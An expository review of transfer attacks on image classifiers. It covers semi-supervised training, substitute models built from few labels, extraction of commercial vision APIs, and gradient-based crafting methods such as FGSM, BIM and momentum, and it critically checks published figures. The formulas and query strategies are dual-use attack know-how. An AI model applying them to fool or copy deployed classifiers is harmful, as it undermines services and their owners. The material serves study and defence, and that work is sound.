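# Transfer attacks with substitute models and pseudo-labels against semi-supervised image classifiers

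## Semi-supervised classifiers, adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

A semi-supervised image classifier is a neural network that learns to sort images into classes from a small set of labeled images and a much larger set of unlabeled ones. During training, the network assigns its own labels to the unlabeled images and learns from those labels too. Engineers use this method when images are easy to get but expensive to label, as with medical scans that only a doctor can label.

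Like other neural networks, these classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network misclassifies. The most direct way to make one requires access to the network's internals. An attacker without that access can use a transfer attack, which involves training a separate network (the substitute model) for the same task, making adversarial examples on it, and sending them to the network under attack (the target model). The target model often misclassifies them too.

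If the target's few labeled images come from a public dataset, the attacker can start from the same images. An attacker with few labels can also use semi-supervised training to get a better substitute model.

### How a semi-supervised classifier learns

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, reduces the leading methods to one procedure. The model, with current weights θ, predicts a label ŷ = f(u; θ) for each unlabeled image u. A label assigned by a model is called a pseudo-label. The pair (u, ŷ) joins the training set as though a person had labeled the image, and ordinary supervised training continues on all the data. The process repeats as the weights change, so the pseudo-labels change too. In a two-stage version, the trainer fits an auxiliary model to the labeled images, uses it to label all the others, and then trains the final classifier on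 both sets.

Carlini explains how a model can learn from its own guesses. Early in training, the model gets the labeled images right, and because networks mostly give similar answers to similar inputs, it soon gets nearby unlabeled images right too. Once its confidence in those images is high enough, training treats them as labeled, and the process repeats with the unlabeled images near them.

In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on only 250 labeled images misclassified about 39% of the test images. When they added the rest of the training images without labels, the error fell to about 5%.

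FixMatch, the method behind that result, makes two altered versions of every unlabeled image. The weak version is a possible mirror flip and a shift of at most 12.5%. The strong version is a heavy distortion: random changes of color, contrast, angle and so on, with a patch blanked out. The model first computes class probabilities q for the weak version. If the largest of them reaches a threshold τ, usually 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the model trains to predict it on the strong version. If not, the image drops out for this step. As a loss over a batch:

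ℓᵤ = (1/μB) · Σ 1(max q ≥ τ) · H(q̂, p(y | strong version))

Here q̂ is the pseudo-label, H is the cross-entropy (the usual penalty for giving the labeled class a low probability), and the indicator 1(…) is one for images that pass the threshold and zero otherwise. Each batch has B labeled images and μB unlabeled ones, 64 and 448 in most of the experiments. The full training loss adds this term to the ordinary loss on the labeled images.

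Two unlabeled photographs, with invented numbers, show how FixMatch uses its confidence threshold of 0.95. On the weak version of the first, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97, which is above the threshold, so "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. On the strong version it gives "cat" only 0.60, so the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. On the weak version of the second photograph, the model gives "dog" 0.80. That guess may well be correct, but it is below the threshold, so the photograph adds nothing to the loss. It can contribute later if the model's top probability for it rises above the threshold.

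Raising the threshold gives fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels. On one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Sohn and colleagues found that every unlabeled image passed a threshold of 0.25, 6.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong at the end of training, and the test error was 6.4%. At 0.95, 98% of the images passed, 3.5% of their labels were wrong, and the test error was 4.8%. At 0.99, only 2.1% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier was very slightly worse. For ImageNet, which is much larger and harder, they lowered the threshold to 0.7.

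So even a good semi-supervised classifier has trained on roughly a thousand or more wrong labels, and it risks entrenching them. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, call this confirmation bias: when the model's own targets are wrong and carry too much weight, they keep it from learning anything new. Their remedy, Mean Teacher, trains the network to match targets from a second copy, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights. *MixMatch* (2019) guesses a label by averaging the model's predictions over several altered copies of an image, sharpens that average toward its leading class, and blends images and labels in pairs before training on them. Yang, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Improving Performance of Semi-Supervised Learning by Adversarial Attacks*, describe *FlexMatch* (2021) as a variant of FixMatch that replaces the single fixed threshold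 with flexible ones. *SimMatch* (Zheng, You and colleagues, 2022) trains the model to give two altered views of an image the same class and the same pattern of similarity to other images.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Yang and colleagues use adversarial examples to pick out trustworthy pseudo-labels, a peaceful purpose, but their definition is the standard one. Let x be an image with true label y, and let F(x) be the class that the model assigns to it. An adversarial example is an image x′ for which

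F(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The second condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255, or about 0.03, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets a value of 120 end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values. Each change is small, but the attacker chooses their directions together so that their combined effect misleads the classifier.

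The attacker chooses the pixel changes by computing how the model's loss varies with each pixel value, then moving the pixels so that the loss rises. This calculation requires the model's weights, so an attacker who doesn't have the target's weights runs it on a substitute model.

The attack alters only the images given to the trained classifier, whereas a poisoning attacker plants images in the training set. Carlini could cause misclassifications of his choice by planting images that made up just 0.1% of the unlabeled data.

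### What the attacker knows

The strongest attacker has the target model's architecture and weights, and perhaps its training data. In this white-box setting, the attacker can compute gradients on the target itself and so needs no substitute model or transfer. Few outsiders have this access, but white-box results are a useful baseline for measuring how much less effective a transfer attack is.

A weaker attacker lacks the model but has the labeled images used to train it, which allows a gray-box attack through shared labels. This would be a strong assumption for an ordinary supervised classifier, because the labeled images are its entire training set. A semi-supervised classifier may have only 250 or 4,000 labeled images, and trainers often take them from public collections. The attacker still does not know which unlabeled images the trainer used, what pseudo-labels they received, or which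 method and architecture the trainer chose. Carlini also assumes the attacker has part of the labeled set and calls this "not a completely unrealistic assumption", since such data can leak through security holes or through attacks that extract training examples from a model. The assumption does not fit a company that labels its own images and keeps them private.

An experiment in *FixMatch*, which Sohn and colleagues ran for other reasons, offers weak evidence that a model trained on the same labels as the target will resemble it. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a single labeled image per class, drawing four such sets of ten at random and training four models on each. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% over all the runs but varied far less within a set. All four models from one set landed between 61% and 67%, and those from another between 68% and 75%. With so few labels, the choice of labeled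 images therefore determines much of the classifier's accuracy. The evidence is weak because two models with equal accuracy can make quite different mistakes. The same labels don't guarantee equal accuracy either, since with one fixed set of 40 labels, changing only the random seed moved the error from 5.5% to 13.3%.

In the black-box setting, the attacker has no inside information but can send images to the target and read its answers. The attack is easier if the target returns a probability for every class, because the attacker can then see whether a small change to an image has made the model less sure. It is harder if the target returns only the label. Some black-box attackers don't use a substitute and instead search for each altered image by trial and error on the target. This takes many queries, which *Spanning Attack* (2020) attributes to the large number of dimensions in an image.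 *SemiAdv* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 15,000 queries per image for one such method on ImageNet, and points out that a defender can detect this kind of search by counting how often the same input comes in. The SemiAdv attacker therefore sees only labels, submits each image once, and uses the answers to train a substitute.

The attacker with the least knowledge has only a handful of images of the kind the target classifies. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) starts from such a collection, ten pictures of each handwritten digit, and combines it with queries to the target. The target labels the hundred pictures, and the attacker trains a substitute on them, generates synthetic images, has the target label those too, and repeats the process. Without queries, the attacker would have to label the pictures by hand and hope that the substitute's decision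 boundaries are close to the target's.

Real attackers will often have some mixture of these things. Checking which mixture the attacker had in each study helps when comparing results, because "black-box" can mean access to anything from a hundred labels to unlimited probability scores.

### Three jobs for a pseudo-label

Pseudo-labels turn up at three points in this attack, and descriptions of it run them together easily.

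The target is semi-supervised because its trainer uses pseudo-labels to learn from unlabeled images. This happens before the attack, and a wrong pseudo-label during this training can cause a lasting error in the classifier.

The attacker may use pseudo-labels to train the substitute. In SemiAdv, the target labels some of the attacker's images and the substitute predicts labels for the rest. Because the substitute is meant to imitate the target, its training labels should match the target's output, even when that output is wrong. If the target classifies a certain truck as a car, "car" is the useful label for that truck. Fan and colleagues attacked targets trained on fully labeled data, so only the attacker used semi-supervised learning.

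Finally, the attacker needs a label for the image to be altered, because the basic attack pushes the image away from a class that the attacker must name. This label is called the crafting label. The attacker can use the true label if they know it, or a model's guess otherwise. A wrong guess can make the attack ineffective. For example, if the image shows a dog and the crafting label is "cat", pushing the image away from "cat" may move it toward "dog", the correct class.

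None of the three implies either of the others. Against either kind of target, an attacker can train the substitute only on human labels and craft adversarial examples with a pseudo-label, or train it with pseudo-labels and craft with a human label.

### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the target classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the same share after the attacker has altered them. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the clean accuracy.

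Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right before the attack and 200 right after it. Its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 20%, which is a drop of 60 percentage points, or a relative drop of 75% (60/80). A reader who takes "accuracy fell by 75%" to mean percentage points will think the classifier has 5% accuracy left instead of 20%. The relative figure also doesn't show the starting accuracy, since a fall from 40% to 10% is also a 75% relative drop but only 30 points.

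The attack success rate is more of a problem because it includes images that the target misclassified before the attack. Fan and colleagues define it as the target's misclassification rate on the adversarial images and compute it over whole test sets. The attack above has a success rate of 80% by this definition, since the target misclassifies 800 of the 1,000 altered images, but 200 images were misclassified before they were altered. The definition of an adversarial example allows this, because an unaltered image that the model misclassifies satisfies both conditions with a change of zero. If those 200 images stay misclassified, the attack succeeded on 600 of the 800 images that the target had classified correctly, a success rate of 75%.

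The difference is small for an accurate target, but for a semi-supervised classifier on a hard task it can account for much of the reported success rate. Sohn and colleagues found that FixMatch with 400 labels had an error of about 49% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. An attack on that classifier that changed no pixels would have a success rate of about 49%. A success rate of this kind should therefore be reported with the target's clean accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is 100% minus the success rate, and subtracting it from clean accuracy gives the drop.

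All of these measures concern the target. Studies usually evaluate the substitute by its agreement with the target, meaning how closely its answers match the target's, but they compute agreement in different ways. Comparing the two models' accuracies is a poor way to estimate agreement, because two classifiers that are each 80% accurate can disagree on as many as 40% of the images.

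## Training a substitute model when labels are few

A substitute model is only useful if it classifies images much as the target does, and a neural network usually needs thousands of labeled images to classify well. An attacker with a hundred labels has to compensate for the missing ones. Since 2016, researchers have tried querying the target for labels, learning from unlabeled images, choosing queries carefully, and training unusual networks that need only twenty images.

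### Letting the target label synthetic images

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained on images they uploaded. The classifier labeled 94.97% of digits correctly. The researchers could not see the network or the training method, and the service returned only a label for each query. They built one substitute from 150 test images in MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad.

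After its first round of training, the trackpad substitute got only 18.70% of test digits right, so it needed more labels. Random noise was useless as a source of queries, because substitutes trained on the target's answers to it failed to learn. Papernot and colleagues instead made new images from old ones:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_c(x)/∂x)

Here c is the class that the target assigned to image x, F_c is the substitute's score for that class, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The derivative shows whether each pixel value must rise or fall to increase the score, and the method changes each value by λ in that direction. The new images follow the directions in which the substitute's output changes most, where the target's labels are most informative about its decision boundaries.

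Each round of labeling and retraining doubles the number of images. Six rounds turned the 100 trackpad digits into 6,400 labeled images and raised the substitute's accuracy to 67.00%, while the MNIST-based substitute reached 81.20%. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with the trackpad substitute and 84.24% of those made with the MNIST-based one. That budget is nearly ten times the 8/255 commonly used for color photographs, although people can still read the digits.

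Doubling the training set every round soon requires many queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits the number by letting the set double only in the first σ rounds. In each later round, the attacker picks κ images at random and makes new ones only from those. Starting from n images, the attacker then needs n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries for ρ rounds instead of n·2^ρ. With 100 starting images, six rounds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, the total falls from 6,400 queries to 2,000.

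Among substitutes trained the same way, higher accuracy does seem to help adversarial examples transfer. Papernot and colleagues trained nine substitutes of different designs against one digit classifier. The substitutes' accuracies ranged from 69% to 83%, and the target misclassified between 43% and 76% of their adversarial examples. The correlation between the two works out to about 0.88, or 0.81 without the one substitute that shared the target's architecture. The paper nonetheless concluded that accuracy has no strong connection with transfer, based on a smaller comparison of three traffic-sign substitutes. The least accurate of these (60.12%, against 71.42% for the others) did as well as the other two or better.

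### Supervised training on a few labels

An attacker who has the target's labeled images can train on them directly. This requires no queries that the target's owner could notice, but a small labeled set produces a poor substitute model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), a study of how to copy a classifier using its answers, tested substitutes against a CIFAR-10 target that was 95.75% accurate. A substitute trained on 250 labels from the target matched the target's answer on 53.61% of test images. Agreement rose to 73.96% with 1,000 labels and 87.37% with 4,000.

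Those labels came from querying the target, and such labels are slightly better for training a substitute than human labels. The same study trained substitutes on about 130,000 ImageNet images to copy a target that had learned from a billion Instagram photographs. Agreement with the target over the five most likely classes was 84.96% for a substitute trained on human labels and 86.36% for one trained on the target's class probabilities, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. An attacker with shared labels may therefore lose little by sending no queries, but 130,000 labels is a large set, and the result could differ with 250.

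*Spanning Attack* also used a small dataset, with an adapted version of an existing attack that trains its substitutes on labeled data. Success rates were between 59% and 69% on three ImageNet classifiers, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of training a reliable substitute on so little data.

### Adding unlabeled images

Semi-supervised training is the obvious remedy for a shortage of labels, and *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* tested it with MixMatch. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, it raised agreement with the target model from 53.61% to 88.79%, higher than supervised training reached with 4,000 queries. With 1,000 queries, agreement was 91.39%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, 250 queries gave 96.38% agreement, compared with 79.48% without the unlabeled images.

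These attackers had a large advantage because their unlabeled images were the target's own training set with the labels removed. The gains were also smaller on ImageNet, a harder task for which the study used a different method. There, the substitute was also trained to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which requires no class labels. This raised the agreement of a large substitute from 86.36% to 88.16% and hardly helped a smaller one.

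*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) tested MixMatch on commercial services that recognize emotions in photographs of faces. Against Microsoft's service, MixMatch improved agreement by little more than one point. Against Amazon's, the average gain was 5.9 points, and it was largest when labels were scarcest, with agreement rising from 41.41% to 49.73% at 256 queries. These gains are much smaller than the 35-point jump on CIFAR-10, which is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would get from a real service. The paper suggests that commercial services are harder to copy because they run more complex networks trained on far more data.

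### Choosing which images to query

If the attacker can get only a few labels, it seems sensible to choose the images carefully. Active learning does this by using the substitute's current state to determine the next queries. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (Li, 2018) used white-box attacks to generate candidate images and then selected which to send. The method cut the number of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by more than 90% and produced a substitute more than 85% similar to the target.

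Liang and colleagues had much less success on the commercial services. Their version chose images spread widely across the substitute's internal representation. On one set of faces, it did worse than random choice at every partial budget they tried, for example 74.56% agreement against 75.94% after 1,024 queries. On another, it was slightly worse up to about 2,000 queries and slightly better above 4,000. They point to a circular problem, in which choosing images well requires a good substitute, but the attacker has used up the query budget by the time the substitute is good.

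Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, improved the substitute before the first query. They pretrained part of it on unlabeled images with MoCo, a method that teaches a network to represent two distorted copies of an image similarly and different images differently. Then they queried the target with the images the substitute was least certain about. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the substitute's agreement with the target was 71.75%, compared with 35.38% for random queries and no pretraining. The method also worked when the attacker's unlabeled images came from classes that the target did not recognize. In that setting, 1,000 queries on STL-10 gave 62.69% agreement, compared with 30.26%.

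The comparison overstates the method's benefit because the 35.38% baseline is very weak. Ordinary supervised training with 1,000 queries gave 73.96% agreement in the 2019 extraction study, slightly more than Zhao and colleagues got with pretraining. The two studies used different networks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Zhao and colleagues showed that pretraining greatly improves a large network that otherwise learns badly from 1,000 small pictures. It is unclear whether pretraining beats ordinary training of a better-suited network, and on these numbers MixMatch looks stronger than either. The choice of pretraining task also matters, since auto-encoders, which learn to compress and rebuild images, got only about 38%.

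Liang and colleagues found only a slight benefit from starting with a substitute pretrained on ImageNet or on a large collection of faces. Their standard attack obtained about 12,000 labels on one of the face datasets, which may be enough for a network to learn most of what it would have learned from pretraining.

Querying the target model need not be expensive. Zhao and colleagues spent $2.16 on 1,800 queries to a commercial service that flags images unsuitable for the workplace, and their substitute model agreed with the service 95.1% of the time. The task has only two classes, so random guessing would match it about half the time.

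### Substitutes from twenty images

In the no-box setting, an attacker can't query the target model and doesn't have its training data. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) gave this attacker at most 20 labeled images from two classes, including the image to be altered. A conventional classifier trained on so few images memorizes them and learns almost nothing that applies to other images, so Li, Guo and Chen trained auto-encoders instead.

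In the most effective version of the attack, the attacker picks one image from each class as its prototype. The attacker then trains the auto-encoder to turn every picture of a dog, for example, into the dog prototype and every picture of a cat into the cat prototype, with squared pixel error as the penalty. To do this, the auto-encoder must learn to distinguish the classes. To make an adversarial example, the attacker alters an image so that the auto-encoder's output moves away from the prototype of the image's own class relative to the other prototype. The attack uses computation in place of labels and queries, since each image needs its own small training run of up to 15,000 steps.

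Li and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and tested eight standard classifiers on them. The classifiers' average accuracy was 81.29% when the alterations were made with conventionally trained substitutes and 57.78% when they were made with a plain auto-encoder, which only rebuilds its input. It fell to 45.35% with an auto-encoder trained to turn rotated images upright, and to 31.26% with the prototype method, which used 20 output branches, each with its own pair of prototypes.

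That last figure is lower than the 36.26% Li and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 pretrained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets. Twenty images can't be more useful for training than a million, so the crafting methods probably explain part of the result. They added a second stage to the attack on their auto-encoders to improve transfer, but describe only a basic iterative attack for the ResNet. The perturbation budget of 0.1 is also about three times 8/255. Even so, it is hard to attribute the 50-point gap between the conventional substitutes and the auto-encoders to these differences alone.

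It also shows that accuracy is a limited guide to choosing a substitute. When used to classify new images from their two classes, the auto-encoders were 73.12% accurate, compared with 68.49% for a conventional substitute trained on the same images. The accuracies differed by under five points, but the damage differed by ten times as much. Accuracy may help to rank substitutes of one kind, as it did with Papernot's digits, but it is little help in deciding which kind to train.

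### How SemiAdv trains its substitute

In SemiAdv, an attack by Fan and colleagues, the attacker has the target model label a random part of the attacker's image pool. The attacker makes all the queries before training the substitute, and the rest of the pool stays unlabeled.

At every training step, the attacker draws a batch of queried images and a batch of unlabeled ones, and alters them all by operations such as cropping and resizing. Each unlabeled image gets N altered copies. The substitute predicts class probabilities for every copy, and the average of those predictions is the first draft of the pseudo-label:

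p̄ = (1/N) · Σ M′(x̂ᵢ)

where M′ is the substitute and x̂ᵢ the i-th altered copy. Averaging reduces the influence of any single unlucky crop. The attacker then sharpens the draft, so that the leading class gains probability and the others lose it:

p_k = p̄_k^(1/T) / Σⱼ p̄_j^(1/T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches zero the probability of the most likely class approaches 1. Fan and colleagues set T to 0.5, which means squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares. If the average prediction for an image is 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

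This pseudo-label is softer than FixMatch's because it keeps some probability on every class. There is also no confidence threshold, so training includes even images for which the substitute's predictions are very uncertain.

Next comes mixing. The attacker pairs each image with another from the combined batches and blends both the pixels and the labels:

x′ = ζx + (1 − ζ)x̂ and p′ = ζp + (1 − ζ)p̂

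The weight ζ is random but never below one half, so the first image contributes at least as much as the second. If the target classified an image as a cat and ζ is 0.8, blending it with the image above gives a label of about 0.93 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.02 for fox. Pseudo-labels therefore have a small effect on the labeled batch too.

Finally, the substitute's weights are updated to reduce a two-part loss. The first part, for blends that started from a queried image, is the cross-entropy between the blended label and the substitute's prediction. The second, for blends that started from an unlabeled image, is the squared difference between the two. The printed formula adds these parts without weighting them, but the list of settings includes a weight of 75. Anyone reproducing the attack would have to guess that this weight multiplies the second part, which would greatly increase the influence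 of guessed labels relative to labels from queries.

Fan and colleagues describe SemiAdv as the first black-box attack to use unlabeled data through semi-supervised learning. Its training method is older. It uses the same guessed labels, mixing and two-part loss as MixMatch, as described in *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023), and the 2019 extraction study had already trained substitutes that way. The newer part is using such a substitute to make adversarial examples and counting how many fool the target.

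### What SemiAdv achieved on CIFAR-10

Fan and colleagues split the training images in half. They trained the target on one half with all its labels and gave the attacker the other half without labels. For CIFAR-10, each half had 25,000 images. This split is fairer than giving the attacker the target's own training images, but both halves still come from the same source, which a real attacker could only approximate. Since all three targets were fully supervised, the experiment provides no direct evidence about semi-supervised ones.

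The attacker used two substitute architectures, EfficientNet and Wide ResNet-28. The CIFAR-10 results below are averaged over the pairings of substitute and target, and are shown alongside the agreement of two versions of Li's active-learning attack.

| Queries | SemiAdv agreement | Active-learning agreement | SemiAdv success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.68% | 53.51% and 53.61% | 47.47% |
| 200 | 65.00% | 52.71% and 57.13% | 62.05% |
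| 400 | 74.26% | 57.13% and 64.71% | 73.75% |
| 800 | 79.80% | 55.82% and 74.73% | 78.87% |
| 1,600 | 84.87% | 63.64% and 77.47% | 84.26% |

The first few hundred labels raise the attack's success rate the most. Going from 100 to 400 queries adds 26 points, and the next 1,200 add fewer than 11.

Agreement and success rate are closely correlated in this table, but both rise with the number of queries, so they would rise together even if neither caused the other. With 100 queries on MNIST, the substitute had higher agreement with its target (95.21%) than any substitute on CIFAR-10, but a lower success rate (79.38%) than the best of them. The agreement column may also be a weak guide to real agreement, because Fan and colleagues say they measured similarity by accuracy and discuss it as closeness in accuracy on the test data.

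The substitute's architecture mattered most when labels were scarcest. With 100 queries, adversarial examples made on EfficientNet succeeded 56.26% of the time, compared with 38.67% for those made on Wide ResNet. Wide ResNet was ahead by 200 queries, 63.25% to 60.84%, and at 1,600 it led 85.52% to 82.99%. The gap at 100 queries may be partly due to chance, since the choice of which images were labeled could by itself change FixMatch's accuracy by tens of points when labels were very few. On MNIST, EfficientNet stayed ahead throughout. Liang and colleagues, using far more labels, found that most modern architectures copied the commercial services about equally well, which is consistent with the narrowing gap.

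### Checking the claims against the numbers

Fan and colleagues say in their abstract that SemiAdv needs a few hundred queries on average for a success rate above 90%, but their own results are lower. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 73.75% with 400 queries and never reached 90%. Even on MNIST, an easy task, one of the six pairings passed 90% with 800 queries, and the average passed it only at 1,600.

SemiAdv has an advantage over active learning at larger budgets, but at 100 queries its agreement was about two points lower. Fan and colleagues still report a higher success rate for SemiAdv with very few queries. If its substitutes were no better, the difference probably came from how it crafts adversarial examples, since the two attacks use different methods. At larger budgets, Fan and colleagues describe a 12-point lead on CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of queries, but the accompanying table lists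 6,400 queries for active learning and 1,600 for SemiAdv. If the table is right, the text understates SemiAdv's advantage.

The claimed saving in queries, up to a factor of twelve, depends on which attack SemiAdv is compared with. Two attacks that search by trial and error had practically the same success rate on CIFAR-10, with BO-ADMM reaching 84.10% after 4,630 queries and SignHunter 85.00% after 12,510. SemiAdv used 1,600 queries, about a third as many as BO-ADMM and an eighth as many as SignHunter. Once the attacker has the substitute, further adversarial examples need no more queries, while a search has to start again for each new image. SemiAdv's advantage therefore grows with the number of images the attacker wants to alter.

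The success rates cannot be converted into accuracy drops because Fan and colleagues do not report the targets' clean accuracy. They also do not state the perturbation budget, saying only that it is the one used in an earlier attack, DaST.

SemiAdv compares less well with the older extraction study, whose MixMatch substitute reached 88.79% agreement with the target on CIFAR-10 using 250 queries. SemiAdv's agreement was lower even with 1,600 queries. The earlier attacker had twice as many unlabeled images, all from the target's training set, and received class probabilities, while SemiAdv receives only labels. The training runs and networks also differed. Together, these differences outweighed SemiAdv's more than 1,300 extra queries, but no experiment separates their effects.

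### How wrong pseudo-labels feed back into the substitute

A pseudo-label is wrong here if it differs from the target's answer. The target labeled the queried images, so only the rest of the pool can have wrong labels, and with few queries that is nearly the whole pool. If the substitute disagrees with the target as often on the attacker's images as it appears to on test images, judging by SemiAdv's figures, then about 12,000 of the 24,900 pseudo-labels are wrong after 100 queries, and about 3,500 of 23,400 are wrong after 1,600.

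Sharpening can make such errors permanent. The image in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.3 for dog. If the target would have classified it as a dog, sharpening reinforces the wrong class by raising cat to 0.66. If the substitute learned to match that label exactly, the next round would raise cat to 0.87, and the one after to 0.98. The attacker doesn't query the target during these rounds. Sharpening would have strengthened dog instead if dog had been slightly ahead at the start, so the outcome depends on which class led when the substitute had learned the least. FixMatch's threshold would have kept this image out of training.

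Carlini calls the underlying weakness of semi-supervised learning under-specification, meaning that a few labels don't determine how the model should label everything else. This is worse for SemiAdv because the attacker picks queries at random, without knowing their classes. With 100 queries, each CIFAR-10 class gets about ten labels on average, but the least represented class will often get only five or six. When two classes look alike, the model may assign some images from the class with fewer labels to the other class early in training and keep them there.

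Several parts of the training counteract this. Real training is slower than the example, and training on the queried images keeps moving the substitute back toward the target's answers. If one of those images is a dog that looks like the mislabeled image, learning from it also raises the mislabeled image's dog probability, and once dog becomes the most likely class, sharpening raises it further. More queries make such a similar image more likely, which would explain why SemiAdv gains so much between 100 and 400 queries. The squared penalty also limits the effect of errors because it can't exceed 2 for any one image, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. A weight of 75 on that part of the loss would remove much of this protection.

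Liang and colleagues found that with MixMatch, the substitute matched the target's predicted class more often on ordinary images but less often on adversarial examples. With 2,048 queries to Amazon's service, agreement on adversarial examples fell from 18.59% to 15.70%. They argue that MixMatch's blended images teach the substitute smooth transitions between classes, while the target's real boundaries have sharp bends that matter for adversarial examples.

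The evidence for this is weak. It comes from one service and one dataset, both figures are close to the one in eight expected from guessing, and with 512 queries the difference was smaller than the measurement error. The measure also counts it as disagreement when the target and the substitute pick different wrong classes, even though an attacker who only wants a mistake has succeeded. SemiAdv blends its images in much the same way and still fooled its CIFAR-10 targets more than 80% of the time, so any harm from smoothing did not stop the attack there.

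## Making adversarial examples with true labels or pseudo-labels

After training a substitute model, the attacker chooses a crafting method and, for most methods, a crafting label, which is the class the method pushes the image away from.

### One step or many

The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the substitute's loss, y is the crafting label, and ∇ₓJ is the slope of J with respect to each pixel value. Like Papernot and colleagues' method for making synthetic images, FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels near the image. The formula gives the exact maximum of that function within the budget.

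A made-up example shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose the loss has a slope of magnitude 0.02 with respect to each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values, and each value can change by at most 0.03. If every value changes by 0.03 in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.03, or about 1.84. That would cut the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to about 0.14. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the loss by only about 0.03.

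Real loss functions curve, so the slopes at the original image become less accurate as the image changes. The basic iterative method (BIM, also called I-FGSM) recomputes them after every small step:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Clip moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same formula but starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image. The random start can lead to a higher loss than starting from the original image. Kurakin and colleagues call the name PGD confusing, since BIM also follows a gradient and projects the result back into the budget.

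Momentum FGSM gives the iterative attack a memory of earlier steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and with μ = 0 the method reduces to BIM. Raw gradients vary greatly in size from one step to the next, so the method divides each one by the sum of its absolute values to put all steps on the same scale. If one pixel's scaled slope is +3 at the first step and −1 at the second, BIM moves the pixel up and then down. With μ = 1, the running total is +3 and then +2, so the pixel keeps moving up.

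### Which methods transfer

More steps make an attack stronger against the substitute but can make it weaker against other networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured this on four ImageNet classifiers of the Inception family with a budget of 16/255. They counted how many of the adversarial examples that fooled the network they were made on also fooled another network. Averaged over the twelve source-target pairs of different networks, the rate was about 54% for single-step FGSM and 39% for iterative BIM.

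Much of that gap comes from counting only the images that fooled the substitute. FGSM fools its substitute less often, so its successes are a more select group. When Kurakin and colleagues counted all altered images, the targets misclassified about 51% of those made with FGSM and 46% of those made with BIM. An attacker would therefore gain about five points from using FGSM if they sent every image, and fifteen if they sent only those that fooled the substitute.

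Dong and colleagues explain the trade-off as underfitting and overfitting. A single large step treats the loss as linear, so it exploits the substitute poorly. Many greedy steps can end at a local maximum that exists only in the substitute. Momentum is meant to carry the image past such maxima. In their tests over the twelve pairings of four normally trained ImageNet networks, the average success rate was 28.6% for FGSM, 24.2% for BIM and 52.4% for momentum FGSM. Momentum barely reduced the success rate against the substitute itself, where BIM and momentum FGSM both succeeded at least 98% of the time.

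Dong and colleagues also crafted examples on several substitutes at once by averaging their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. This worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. An attacker with few labels could do the same with several substitutes trained on the same images, although those substitutes may make many of the same mistakes.

SemiAdv's results reverse the order of FGSM and BIM. Fan and colleagues tried four crafting methods on their semi-supervised substitutes, with these success rates on CIFAR-10:

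| Crafting method | 100 queries | 400 queries | 1,600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.57% | 47.87% | 55.60% |
| BIM | 42.15% | 68.68% | 75.60% |
| PGD | 45.88% | 72.08% | 81.80% |
| SemiAdv's variant of PGD | 47.47% | 73.75% | 84.26% |

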